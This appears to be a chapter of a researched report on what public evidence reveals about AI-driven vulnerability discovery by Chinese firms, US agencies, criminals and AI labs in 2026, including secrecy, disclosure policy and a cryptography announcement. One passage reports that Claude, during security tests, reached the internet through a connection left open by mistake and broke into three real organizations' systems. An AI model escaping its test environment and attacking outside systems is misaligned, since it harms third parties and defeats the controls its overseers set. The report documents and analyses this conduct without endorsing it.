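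Most of what outsiders know about the winner comes from the company itself. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that 360 Digital Security Group, part of the same company, finished first and said a system of cooperating AI agents had helped find about half of its flaws for the contest. The company said the system had found close to 1,000 vulnerabilities in total, including more than 50 high-severity ones in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office and Android.

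The agents' role in finding half the flaws could have been anything from finding them unaided to pointing an experienced researcher to a suspicious file. DARPA prohibited human help during the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, but 360 has not described a similar rule for its own work.

The ministry probably knows much more. Its staff could watch the exploits run and question the people who wrote them, so the contest may have given the Chinese government excellent evidence of 360's ability. 360 sells security to government clients, so impressing the ministry also matters more to it than impressing foreign researchers.

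### The two flaws with numbers

360 attached CVE numbers to two of its claims, which gave outsiders something to check. One is CVE-2026-32190, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Office. The company says the flaw had gone unnoticed for about eight years and that its AI agent found it within minutes.

The CVE number shows that the flaw existed. Its age is harder to confirm because Microsoft doesn't publish Office's source code, though an expert who understood the flaw could test old versions for it. Zhou says Microsoft officially recognized an eight-year-old Office flaw that his company found, which fits the description of this one. SecurityWeek doesn't report Microsoft crediting anyone with finding it, so the two accounts can't be fully compared.

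As with AISLE's credits, even a credit to 360 wouldn't show that an AI agent had found the flaw, or how long it took. "Within minutes" may also refer only to the successful run, and 360 hasn't said how many runs it needed.

360's other claim is weaker. It said it had found CVE-2026-24293, a vulnerability in the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system), but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with the discovery. SecurityWeek thinks this casts doubt on 360's claims in general.

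More charitably, 360 may have found the flaw independently and either reported it too late or shown it at the Tianfu Cup and left the authorities to decide what happened next. Rediscovery was common in 2026, as the OpenSSL advisories show. If 360 did find the flaw, it would have lost credit for real work because of China's rules. But a company that had never found the flaw could make the same claim once Microsoft had published the patch. A hash commitment dated before the patch would distinguish the two cases without revealing details to anyone abroad.

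In June, Zhou said the system had found a five-year-old flaw in the Windows kernel, the eight-year-old one in Office and a ten-year-old one in Excel, and that Microsoft had officially recognized all three, according to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026). The article gives no CVE numbers, so it's unclear whether the Windows flaw is the one Microsoft credits to others. If it is, "recognized" can only mean that Microsoft agreed the flaw was real, regardless of who found it.

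### Tulongfeng's 3,432 flaws

Zhou launched the system under the name Tulongfeng at a security conference in Beijing on June 24, 2026, and called it "China's version of Mythos". By then, 360 put its total at 3,432 vulnerabilities, more than three times the figure it had given in the spring. It said Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters could not verify either number, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

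The authorities confirmed 105 of Tulongfeng's 3,432 findings, or 3 percent, but 360 doesn't say how many they examined, so the tool's success rate is unknown. Tulongfeng would be very accurate if they had examined 110 findings and nearly useless if they had examined all 3,432. Anthropic publishes the number examined for its own findings.

It's also uncertain what the authorities confirmed. CBINEWS writes that they confirmed all 105 as high-severity flaws. *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋*, a report on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), mentions only that the national vulnerability database rated several as high-severity.

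According to CBINEWS, Tulongfeng's agents work out which parts of a program an attacker would target, then follow data from file to file looking for mistakes. They build an isolated copy of the program and confirm each finding by writing and running exploit code. If 360 did this for every finding, it has exploit code for thousands of flaws, many of them presumably unpatched. It could submit any number of them for confirmation with little effort, so the figure of 105 seems low.

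Outsiders can check a small part of the total because those flaws are in open-source software. 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), a company press release published by the business magazine Caijing, lists 13 zero-days in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. The project had confirmed 12 of them and fixed 5. The release also lists 23 flaws, 12 of them of high severity or worse, in the AI agent framework OpenClaw and ten products derived from it. These 36 flaws are about 1 percent of the claimed total.

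Twelve confirmed out of 13 is a good record. But experts have studied Flowise and OpenClaw for far less time than OpenSSL, so flaws in them are probably easier to find than the twelve AISLE reported in OpenSSL in January. Other Chinese companies could make similar claims. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), published two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, credits 33 finds to the company's own AI system.

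360's large totals are also hard to interpret because of minor flaws. *让Agent挖漏洞* (李, 2026), an article for the news site DoNews, reports that the company has sent regulators 250,000 vulnerabilities over the years. Tulongfeng's 3,432 finds would be little more than 1 percent of that. A total that large must include a great many minor flaws, and Tulongfeng's finds may as well.

### Why admit a gap?

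In the same speech, Zhou conceded that Chinese models "still have a 20 per cent-30 per cent gap in base capability" compared with American ones. People tend to believe statements against the speaker's interest, and this seems to be one, since a company that claims to match Mythos has no obvious reason to admit weakness.

The admission did Zhou little harm. American export controls on advanced chips had made China's lag in AI common knowledge, and denying it would have made him less credible. The weakness was also mostly in other companies' products. 360 sells a system of agents, security data and tools built around a model, and the worse the underlying models are, the more impressive the system looks if it equals Mythos. Zhou compared the American approach to training a genius hacker and his own to organizing a professional team. AISLE's founder, who also sells a system built around models,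 makes much the same argument.

Zhou's own numbers don't quite support the claim of parity. If Chinese models have 70 to 80 percent of the capability of American ones, 360's system has to improve them by 25 to 43 percent to catch up. In an illustration in Li's article, a model that would score 80 points alone scores 90 with the agent platform, an improvement of 12.5 percent. An improvement of that size would bring Tulongfeng to between 79 and 90 percent of the American level. Both sets of figures are rough, and Zhou gave no unit for the gap, but if the figures are about right, Tulongfeng is still behind.

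The admission also made the pitch more urgent. Zhou told his audience that China had to start looking for flaws before its models caught up, "because we cannot afford to wait." This is an argument for buying 360's system now, and it works only if China's models really are behind.

Most of the intended buyers were Chinese. Zhou gave the speech in Beijing and offered the tools first to critical infrastructure operators and to Chinese suppliers of chips, operating systems and other basic technology. The first companies to join his program included the operating-system maker Kylin and the chip designers Hygon and Phytium. He presented the program as China's counterpart to Project Glasswing, which had left Chinese companies out.

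He may have had Washington in mind too. He described AI that finds vulnerabilities as a national strategic asset, useful for defending infrastructure and for gaining an advantage in attack, and said such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". But the speech gave the United States little reason to believe a threat, because it named no American system that Tulongfeng could break into and offered foreigners hardly anything to test. Domestic customers need less public proof because they can ask 360 for a demonstration.

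### How Mythos looked from Beijing

Zhou's speech is also some of the best evidence of how a rival reacted to Anthropic's disclosures. Leiphone reports that he compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" for the AI age and said it was already a new strategic deterrent. He argued that attack and defense had stayed in balance for thirty years because only a few top experts and national teams could keep finding valuable vulnerabilities. Now, he said, an attacker could copy a skilled hacker as many times as it liked. He warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could see the vulnerabilities in Chinese systems but China could not see those in American systems.

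This reaction is much stronger than that of many of Anthropic's Western critics, who thought it was exaggerating to sell a product. It is also stronger than Libicki's theory would suggest, since a hack of one system should leave a rival unsure about the others. The flaws Anthropic named were in software such as OpenBSD and FFmpeg, yet Zhou moved directly from Mythos to the danger facing Chinese infrastructure. Li's article opens with the same two examples and stresses that experts had missed the OpenBSD flaw for over two decades. A couple of flaws that anyone could check seem to have made the claim about thousands of others easier to believe.

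Zhou was also impressed by the US government's order in June 2026 that Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to a less powerful version of Mythos. 王, in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*, quotes Zhou as explaining that the US government had seen "a new national-level strategic capability" where others saw a large language model. A government gives up revenue and influence when it blocks one of its own companies' exports, so Zhou had some reason to treat the order as evidence that the government believed this. But he may have read too much into it, because the administration cited a narrower worry, according to Quartz, which was a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards.

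Zhou had commercial reasons to sound alarmed, because the more frightening Mythos seemed, the more his customers needed Tulongfeng. His words are therefore weak evidence of what he privately believed, but better evidence of what he expected Chinese officials and executives to find plausible. They also don't show that Anthropic's announcement caused 360 to build the system. Li describes Tulongfeng as the result of two years' work, so 360 must have started long before April 2026, and the announcement changed only how the company marketed it.

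Zhou's opinions are only a clue to official thinking, because he doesn't speak for the government. He sits on China's top political advisory body, but it has more than 2,000 members and doesn't make policy. His company has close ties to the state and ran a center for joint civilian and military work on cybersecurity. Cary reports that 360's chief had earlier called automated vulnerability discovery an "Assassin's Mace", a Chinese term for a weapon that gives a weaker side an advantage over a stronger one. Zhou also objected to sharing flaws abroad a year before the government restricted it. He may have influenced that policy, or he may have known what officials wanted to hear.

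Other signs of official concern are consistent with what he said. Chinese state media wrote of Mythos's "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities", according to AsiaOne. Trivium China (2026) reports that nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies met on June 16 to discuss the risks Mythos posed to finance. Wang Jiang, head of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, was more measured, saying in the Hong Kong Productivity Council's announcement *ai cybersecurity challenge* that AI lowers the barriers to attack but also makes defense more proactive. None of these is a statement of government policy.

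At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude, during security tests, had got onto the internet through a connection left open by mistake and broken into the systems of three real organizations. The next day, *360升级“中国版Mythos”图龙锋，应对AI攻防新风险* (2026), an article on 环球网, the Chinese-language site of the state-run Global Times, opened with the incident and presented an upgrade to Tulongfeng as a response to such risks. Anthropic had reported the incident as a safety lapse, but a rival could also read it as evidence of what Claude could do.

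### Benincasa's assessment

Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies Chinese hacking, examined 360's claims in April for the research group Natto Thoughts. According to SecurityWeek, he judged the company's AI capabilities significant but not equal to the reasoning Anthropic described in Mythos. He thought Google's Big Sleep was a closer comparison, because 360's system speeds up particular stages of the work rather than doing all of it alone. He told Insurance Journal that the claims pointed to a maturing capability, even if 360 had overstated some of them. 360 did not respond to Insurance Journal's request for comment.

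Benincasa's assessment seems about right, though he relied mainly on 360's own Chinese-language announcements, which are better evidence of how the company organizes its work than of how well the work goes. Tulongfeng's launch two months later added larger numbers but little that would change his view.

Benincasa thinks who receives the flaws matters more than the technical comparison. Chinese companies must report vulnerabilities to government agencies, which can use them for intrusions, so he expects improvements in Chinese flaw-finding to "translate more directly into offensive use" than they would in democratic countries. If he is right, the danger is greater than the public evidence suggests. A Chinese company with a system half as good as Mythos could do more for its government's hackers than Anthropic does for American ones, because Anthropic reports the flaws it finds to maintainers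 so they can be fixed.

Rediscovery limits this advantage, because a government that collects a flaw from 360 and keeps it quiet may soon lose it when a researcher in Seoul or Taipei reports the same flaw to Microsoft. This is what happened with CVE-2026-24293, if 360 really did find it first. A steady supply of new flaws would therefore be more useful to an intelligence agency than a large stock of old ones, and Tulongfeng would provide that supply if it works as advertised.

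### Scores that give nothing away

Chinese companies can still show their skill in public without disclosing new flaws. CyberGym, a test built by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, measures whether an AI agent can reproduce a known vulnerability in open-source software from a short description. The details are already public, so neither the company nor the Chinese government loses anything if the agent scores well.

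The Beijing security company NSFOCUS announced that its agent, built on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, had topped the CyberGym ranking with 95.02 percent. An agent from the state-owned operator China Mobile later scored 96.35 percent, according to ChinaTechNews' *How Did China Mobile's AI Agent Score on a Brutal Global Cybersecurity* (2026). State media ranked it first in a narrow category, telecom operators and state-owned enterprises.

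These scores are easier to compare than 360's totals because every agent attempts the same 1,507 tasks. The two agents' scores differ by only 20 tasks, and both are above 95 percent, so the test can no longer distinguish good systems from excellent ones. Some of the flaws may also have been in the models' training data. Most importantly, the agents reproduce each flaw from a description, so they don't have to discover that it exists. Fort's small models had similar help because they were shown the right function.

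China has also continued to hold contests. The final of a new AI Cybersecurity Challenge took place in Hong Kong on August 23, 2026, with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the organizers. Of 290 teams from China and abroad, 40 reached the final, where their AI agents competed in a simulated network. *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026), an article in 中国网信杂志, a magazine on Chinese internet policy, describes the format and the guided tour for observers but doesn't give scores or name the winner.

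## Flaws that governments and attackers keep

China requires software makers to report flaws to the state. The United States has no comparable rule, but American agencies look for flaws themselves and buy others from private sellers. When an agency decides to use a flaw, no advisory or CVE record appears. The public evidence therefore leaves out the flaws that matter most to a state's ability to hack.

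### Who decides in Washington

Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) finds the flaw in Quire, the invented program that unpacks documents. The NSA staff who break into foreign networks to gather intelligence would want to use the flaw, while those who help protect the US government's own networks would want it fixed.

Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure for such conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are the interests each agency has at stake. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, in the newsletter Zero Day, describes how it works. The NSA sends a description of the flaw to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to explain how either choice would affect them. The review board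 includes the CIA and Cyber Command, which want flaws to use, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, which have more to defend. If the agencies can't agree, they vote.

If the board decides to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to do so. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reviews the decision every year. It must reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organizations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

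The government's 2017 charter for the process lists the questions the board should ask. Those about defense include how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, and whether a patch would reach users. Those about offense include how valuable the flaw is for intelligence and whether the agencies have another way to get the same result. The board should also consider relations with industry and other countries. The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

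These criteria give the least guidance on the most valuable flaws. Quire is part of email programs everywhere, so the flaw both endangers American hospitals and banks and is valuable to the NSA. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can reliably estimate the danger. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft has trouble finding out which medical devices and banking machines contain its code.

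An agency does not have to submit a flaw to the board for review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or got it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. It only has to report the flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many flaws it has excluded.

Agencies have also ignored the process. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that in the early years only the NSA reviewed the flaws it found, and did so internally. The public first heard of the process in 2014, when Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL. The intelligence agencies denied having known about Heartbleed and cited the process as evidence that they would have disclosed it. Congress has written only the reporting requirements into law, so a president can change the rest.

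### Thirty-nine disclosures

For years the government said it disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed, without saying how many that was. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gave the first count. In fiscal year 2023, agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new to the board and 10 were flaws it had earlier decided to keep.

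The document gives no count of the flaws that the board kept that year, and the size of the stock can't be worked out from the 39 disclosures alone. The table below estimates the stock at different disclosure rates, starting from the 29 new flaws. It assumes that the board keeps the same number of flaws every year and that each lasts 6.9 years, the average that Ablon and Bogart of RAND estimated for zero-days in 2017. The stock is then the number kept per year times 6.9.

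| Share of new flaws disclosed | New flaws reviewed | Kept that year | Stock built up over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 3 | 22 |
| 50% | 58 | 29 | 200 |
| 25% | 116 | 87 | 600 |

The ten reconsidered flaws allow a rough check. If the stock were only 22 flaws, the board would have disclosed nearly half of it in one year, which doesn't fit an average life of 6.9 years. If 2023 was a typical year and the stock was not shrinking, the board must have kept at least ten new flaws to replace those ten. It would then have disclosed at most 29 of 39 new flaws, or 74 percent, on first review. The 90 percent claim could still be true if it includes flaws the board disclosed later, or if the agencies disclosed unusually many old flaws in 2023.

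None of this covers the purchased flaws that are exempt from review. The law requires the intelligence agencies to report how many disclosed flaws vendors later patched, but the agencies said they do not collect that information. According to Zero Day, they should also have published counts going back to 2018 but had released only the one for 2023.

They also didn't explain why the board changed its mind about the ten old flaws. If other hackers had started using them, that would be useful evidence about how often others rediscover flaws that a government keeps secret. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the document, complained that the public also can't see how often agencies that hack outvote agencies that defend.

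Future disclosure counts could be just as hard to interpret. Jason Healey, who has also worked on strategy at CISA, told Zero Day that the Trump administration could easily make keeping flaws secret the default. Disclosures would then fall even if American hackers found as many flaws as before.

### The flaw the NSA put its name to

Governments usually stay anonymous when they disclose flaws. The NSA made an exception in January 2020, when Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the way Windows checks whether software and websites are genuine, and credited the agency with reporting it. The NSA had reported flaws to Microsoft before but had never accepted public credit.

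Anne Neuberger, who ran the NSA's new Cybersecurity Directorate, told reporters that the agency wanted to build trust. It had reason to, because EternalBlue, the exploit behind the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, was an NSA tool that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years before somebody stole and leaked it. The 2020 flaw also put the government's own Windows computers at risk. Outsiders couldn't rule out less flattering motives. The NSA might have already got what it wanted from the flaw, or it might have feared that a rival had found it.

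Independent researchers verified the flaw within days of the patch, but hardly anyone had doubted that the NSA could find such flaws. The disclosure was more informative about the agency's intentions, though how informative depends on what the NSA gave up by disclosing the flaw, which only the NSA knows. By Green and Long's reasoning, an agency with several other ways into Windows could reveal this one without losing much.

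### Buying instead of finding

A state can also become stronger by buying exploits instead of finding flaws itself. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compares the American and Chinese supply of exploits. It describes an international industry that sells exploits to governments. Much of this industry is secret, even to the buyers. According to the report, about half of the zero-days that Google caught hackers exploiting in 2023 and 2024 were traceable to commercial vendors with government customers.

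The American government prefers to buy from large contractors and wants exploits that are accurate and hard to detect. Middlemen with government connections add to the price. Exploits have become harder to build and more expensive. Small suppliers go from having a lucrative contract to having none. The United States also depends on foreign talent, because most of its investment in domestic training goes to defense.

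China has a far larger domestic pipeline and increasingly recruits from the Middle East and the rest of East Asia. It signs shorter contracts with many firms and outsources whole operations to them. Its hackers also keep using a flaw against targets that haven't installed the patch, which can work for a long time, according to Healey's figures on slow patching. China's buyers therefore get more use out of each flaw than American buyers do, and lose less when somebody else discloses it.

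DeSombre Bernsen wants the United States to spend more on offense, so she has reason to stress the gap. But her comparison also weakens the case for measuring either side's strength by counting flaws. Government customers prefer complete chains of exploits, which combine several flaws to break fully into a phone or a network. An intelligence agency may value one such chain more than a hundred separate crashes.

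She also finds that governments can almost never be sure that they alone have a capability, because others increasingly find the same bugs independently and sellers may supply more than one customer. This makes the exemption for purchases under non-disclosure agreements look worse, since a seller asks for such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw again. The NSA could buy a flaw and be unable to get it fixed, while the seller offers it to another government that uses it against Americans.

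### Why disclosures and state strength can move apart

Companies disclosed flaws much faster in 2026 than in 2025. The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 between January and July 27, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), which puts the year on course for about double the 2025 total. Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and attributed the increase to AI.

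This increase in reported flaws may not have strengthened any government much. When a company reports a flaw to a maintainer, the report helps agencies break into only those targets that are slow to patch. Spies probably don't need most of the reported flaws anyway, because of the software they are in or the kind of flaw they are.

The increase may even have weakened some governments. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that if technology companies use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, agencies that depend on hacking tools will have fewer flaws left to exploit. The middle row of the table above gives a rough size for this effect. A government that keeps 29 flaws a year has a stock of 200 if each lasts 6.9 years. If rediscovery cuts the average life to one year, the stock falls to 29, and the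 government has to find 200 a year to restore it.

A government that has the AI used to find publicly disclosed flaws might be able to find others and keep them secret. Its capability would then grow while the number of flaws it disclosed stayed the same. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that a state with a system like Mythos would probably use it to enter networks quietly and stay there. He expected a government intent on attack to keep the system secret so that nobody would start searching for it. He allowed that such a system has some deterrent value because it raises the country's status, but he thinks hacking is better suited to improving a state's own position in secret than to sending signals.

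On this view, the states best at finding flaws have the least reason to show them, which is the opposite of Spence's job market.

### Whether American agencies share industry's abilities

Industry's findings are evidence of a government's strength if the government can use the same systems, hears about flaws early, or pays companies to do the work. In 2026 there was public evidence of all three in the United States, though much of it came from anonymous sources.

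The most detailed evidence concerns government access to AI models. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or developing autonomous weapons. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the agency was looking for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing Mythos with its other tools, and Mythos's speed had impressed the agency.

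Finding flaws in Microsoft's products is equally useful for defense and attack, but Mythos has also been linked to work that is more clearly offensive. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) summarizes a June Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use the model for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. They did not make clear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the system.

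Two days after Axios's article on the NSA, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps protect civilian agencies and critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Officials were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

If these reports are right, Anthropic's public findings are a reasonable minimum estimate of what the NSA can now find. Even if the company doesn't share its unpublished flaws, the NSA could discover many of them on its own, because finders with similar models often find the same mistakes, as the duplicate reports at OpenSSL suggest. The agency also has specialists who can turn a flaw into a working operation. However, its advantage may not last, because any government can download the best open models, which Semafor puts less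 than a year behind the leading American ones.

The government also arranged to see new models early. In May it signed voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. The tests cover hacking ability, take place in classified settings and use versions with some or all safeguards removed. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar partnerships. Under an executive order of June 2, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Developers may then give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

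A 30-day head start is worth more than it used to be. In the ChinaTalk interview, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, described hacking as a race between those who know about a flaw and those who have to fix it. An agency with the only copy of a new model could spend those 30 days finding flaws before defenders could use the model to find and fix them.

The same order provided for early notice of flaws by setting up a clearinghouse led by the Treasury. The order names the NSA among the agencies that help form it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle, and its announcement, quoted by Inside Privacy (2026), said that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in flaws from across industries. Companies can take part voluntarily. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the clearinghouse's job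 as finding and confirming flaws, deciding which to fix first and coordinating patches. Officials confirmed that it would use Mythos and other closed models, and said that AI now produces so many findings that they need joint review before disclosure (The National CIO Review, *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*).

Gold Eagle exists to get flaws fixed, and nobody has publicly shown that an intelligence agency has exploited a flaw reported to Gold Eagle. But the NSA participates, and a company that submits a flaw cannot see who uses that knowledge before the patch is ready. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though it could help organizations decide what to patch first. Companies also notify the government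 directly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with cryptographic weaknesses before announcing them in December.

Less is known about contracts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber (2026) reports that Cyber Command first had its own budget for AI programs in 2026, and that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models in classified operations. OpenAI was offering governments a model specialized in cybersecurity. A contract shows that an agency can use a model, but not that the agency has used it to find any flaws.

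Buchanan compared Project Glasswing to a private version of the equities process, because Anthropic now has to decide who hears about a flaw and when. The comparison fits, but Anthropic decides only about the flaws it finds. If the NSA finds the same flaw with the same model, the government's own process applies, and the agency can argue for keeping the flaw secret. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that this process must change because AI will find so many more flaws. The deadlines alone suggest they are right, since a board that gives every agency five days to comment can handle the few dozen flaws a year that the 2023 count may imply, but probably not the hundreds a month it could receive from a system like Mythos.

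### Capability that appears only in use

Criminals have no disclosure process, so outsiders learn what criminals can do mainly when they attack or get caught preparing to. On May 11, 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit targeted a popular open-source system administration tool, and the group had planned to use it against many targets at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The group's mistakes probably made the attack fail, and Google told the vendor, which released a patch.

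The group had this ability before anyone outside knew about it, and more careful criminals may have had it earlier. Defenders have far more chances to notice an attack on thousands of machines than a spy agency's break-in at one ministry. Public cases therefore come disproportionately from careless or greedy attackers, and are poor evidence of what the best attackers can do.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, drew the same conclusion. He called the case "the tip of the iceberg" and wrote that if criminals were doing this, states with significant resources probably were too, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. Google also reported that hackers tied to China and North Korea were very interested in using AI to find flaws. Google sells protection against such hackers, and outsiders again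 have to rely on its word because it withheld further details for what Hultquist called "good reasons". His inference is still plausible, since states have more money, better researchers and, in the NSA's case, access to a stronger model than most criminals can get.

The Next Web found that almost none of the new AI-found flaws get exploited, which is reassuring about ordinary crime. The finding is much weaker evidence about attacks by states, because the count includes only detected attacks.

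## The December 2026 cryptography announcement: a finding confirmed but not shown

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them in the preceding months while trying out unreleased models. Cryptography scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and it lets a computer check that a website or program is genuine. Outsiders had no way to test the findings. The companies did not name the weak algorithms, or mathematical methods, and they withheld their own methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

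A weakness of this kind is harder to repair than the flaw in Quire, the invented program that unpacks documents. Quire's maintainers can fix that flaw by adding a line of code. But if the mathematics behind an algorithm is weak, even programs that use it correctly are exposed, and people have to replace it everywhere, which takes years. People had already begun replacing many algorithms because future quantum computers could break them. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, follow standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The two companies said their findings did not affect these standards.

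### Six days of warnings

Anthropic had published a different result earlier that week, on Monday, November 30. It was a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.

In December 2026, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the call the same day.

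The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat in its own notice, but in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, it found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the discoveries mainly endanger information that must stay secret for years. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and a diplomatic cable from 2026 may still be sensitive in 2036.

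On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", concerned algorithms in current use, and posed no immediate threat. He expected only governments to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The same day, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people who said the findings had not compromised RSA-2048, an encryption standard used in online finance.

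Investors sold bitcoin, whose owners authorize payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, another branch of mathematics. Bitcoin fell about 15 percent in a day to around $51,000, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), although there was no public evidence that the findings applied to those signatures. By Saturday it was near $43,300. It rose to about $44,700 after the joint statement but lost the gain the same afternoon. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. These price changes show how seriously traders took the warnings, but they don't confirm the finding, because traders were mostly guessing from public statements.

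Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that nobody had said whether the discoveries weaken the affected algorithms or break them completely. He takes the joint statement to suggest that the companies are not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography. That reads too much into the statement, because a complete break would also pose no immediate threat to the public if the algorithm were little used or if breaking each key cost a billion dollars.

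### Why people believed it

Anthropic had already published cryptographic results that outsiders could examine. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

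Outsiders could check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES attack. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can run it and see it recover keys. The AES attack only makes an impractical search somewhat faster. A computer-checked proof can help verify such a result, but an expert still has to judge whether the theorem matches the claim. These results made it plausible that Anthropic had found something more serious by December, although a good record would also make a false claim plausible.

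The NSA's confirmation is stronger evidence. The agency has the mathematicians to judge such a finding, and a false alarm would damage its standing with the contractors who have to act on its advice. It would also have to rely on two companies to keep quiet about the false alarm. But the NSA has wanted a faster move to post-quantum cryptography for years, so it had a reason to make a modest finding sound serious. It has also given bad advice before. In 2014, NIST withdrew a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents raised suspicions that the agency had built in a back door.

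The NSA's own plans count against the suspicion that it wanted to push people toward new algorithms it can already break. It is moving American national security systems to the same standards, and Johnson notes that it has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the algorithms covered in Anthropic's lattice papers.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had privately asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). If the report is accurate, this request would be better evidence of what the NSA believed than its public warning, because an agency that only wanted to frighten the public would have had little reason to make the request in secret. However, the report relies on unnamed sources, and neither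 the NSA nor the companies had confirmed it.

Britain's confirmation adds less than it seems to, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. British mathematicians may have checked the work themselves, but if they accepted the NSA's assessment, Whitehouse's word "valid" is not a second expert opinion.

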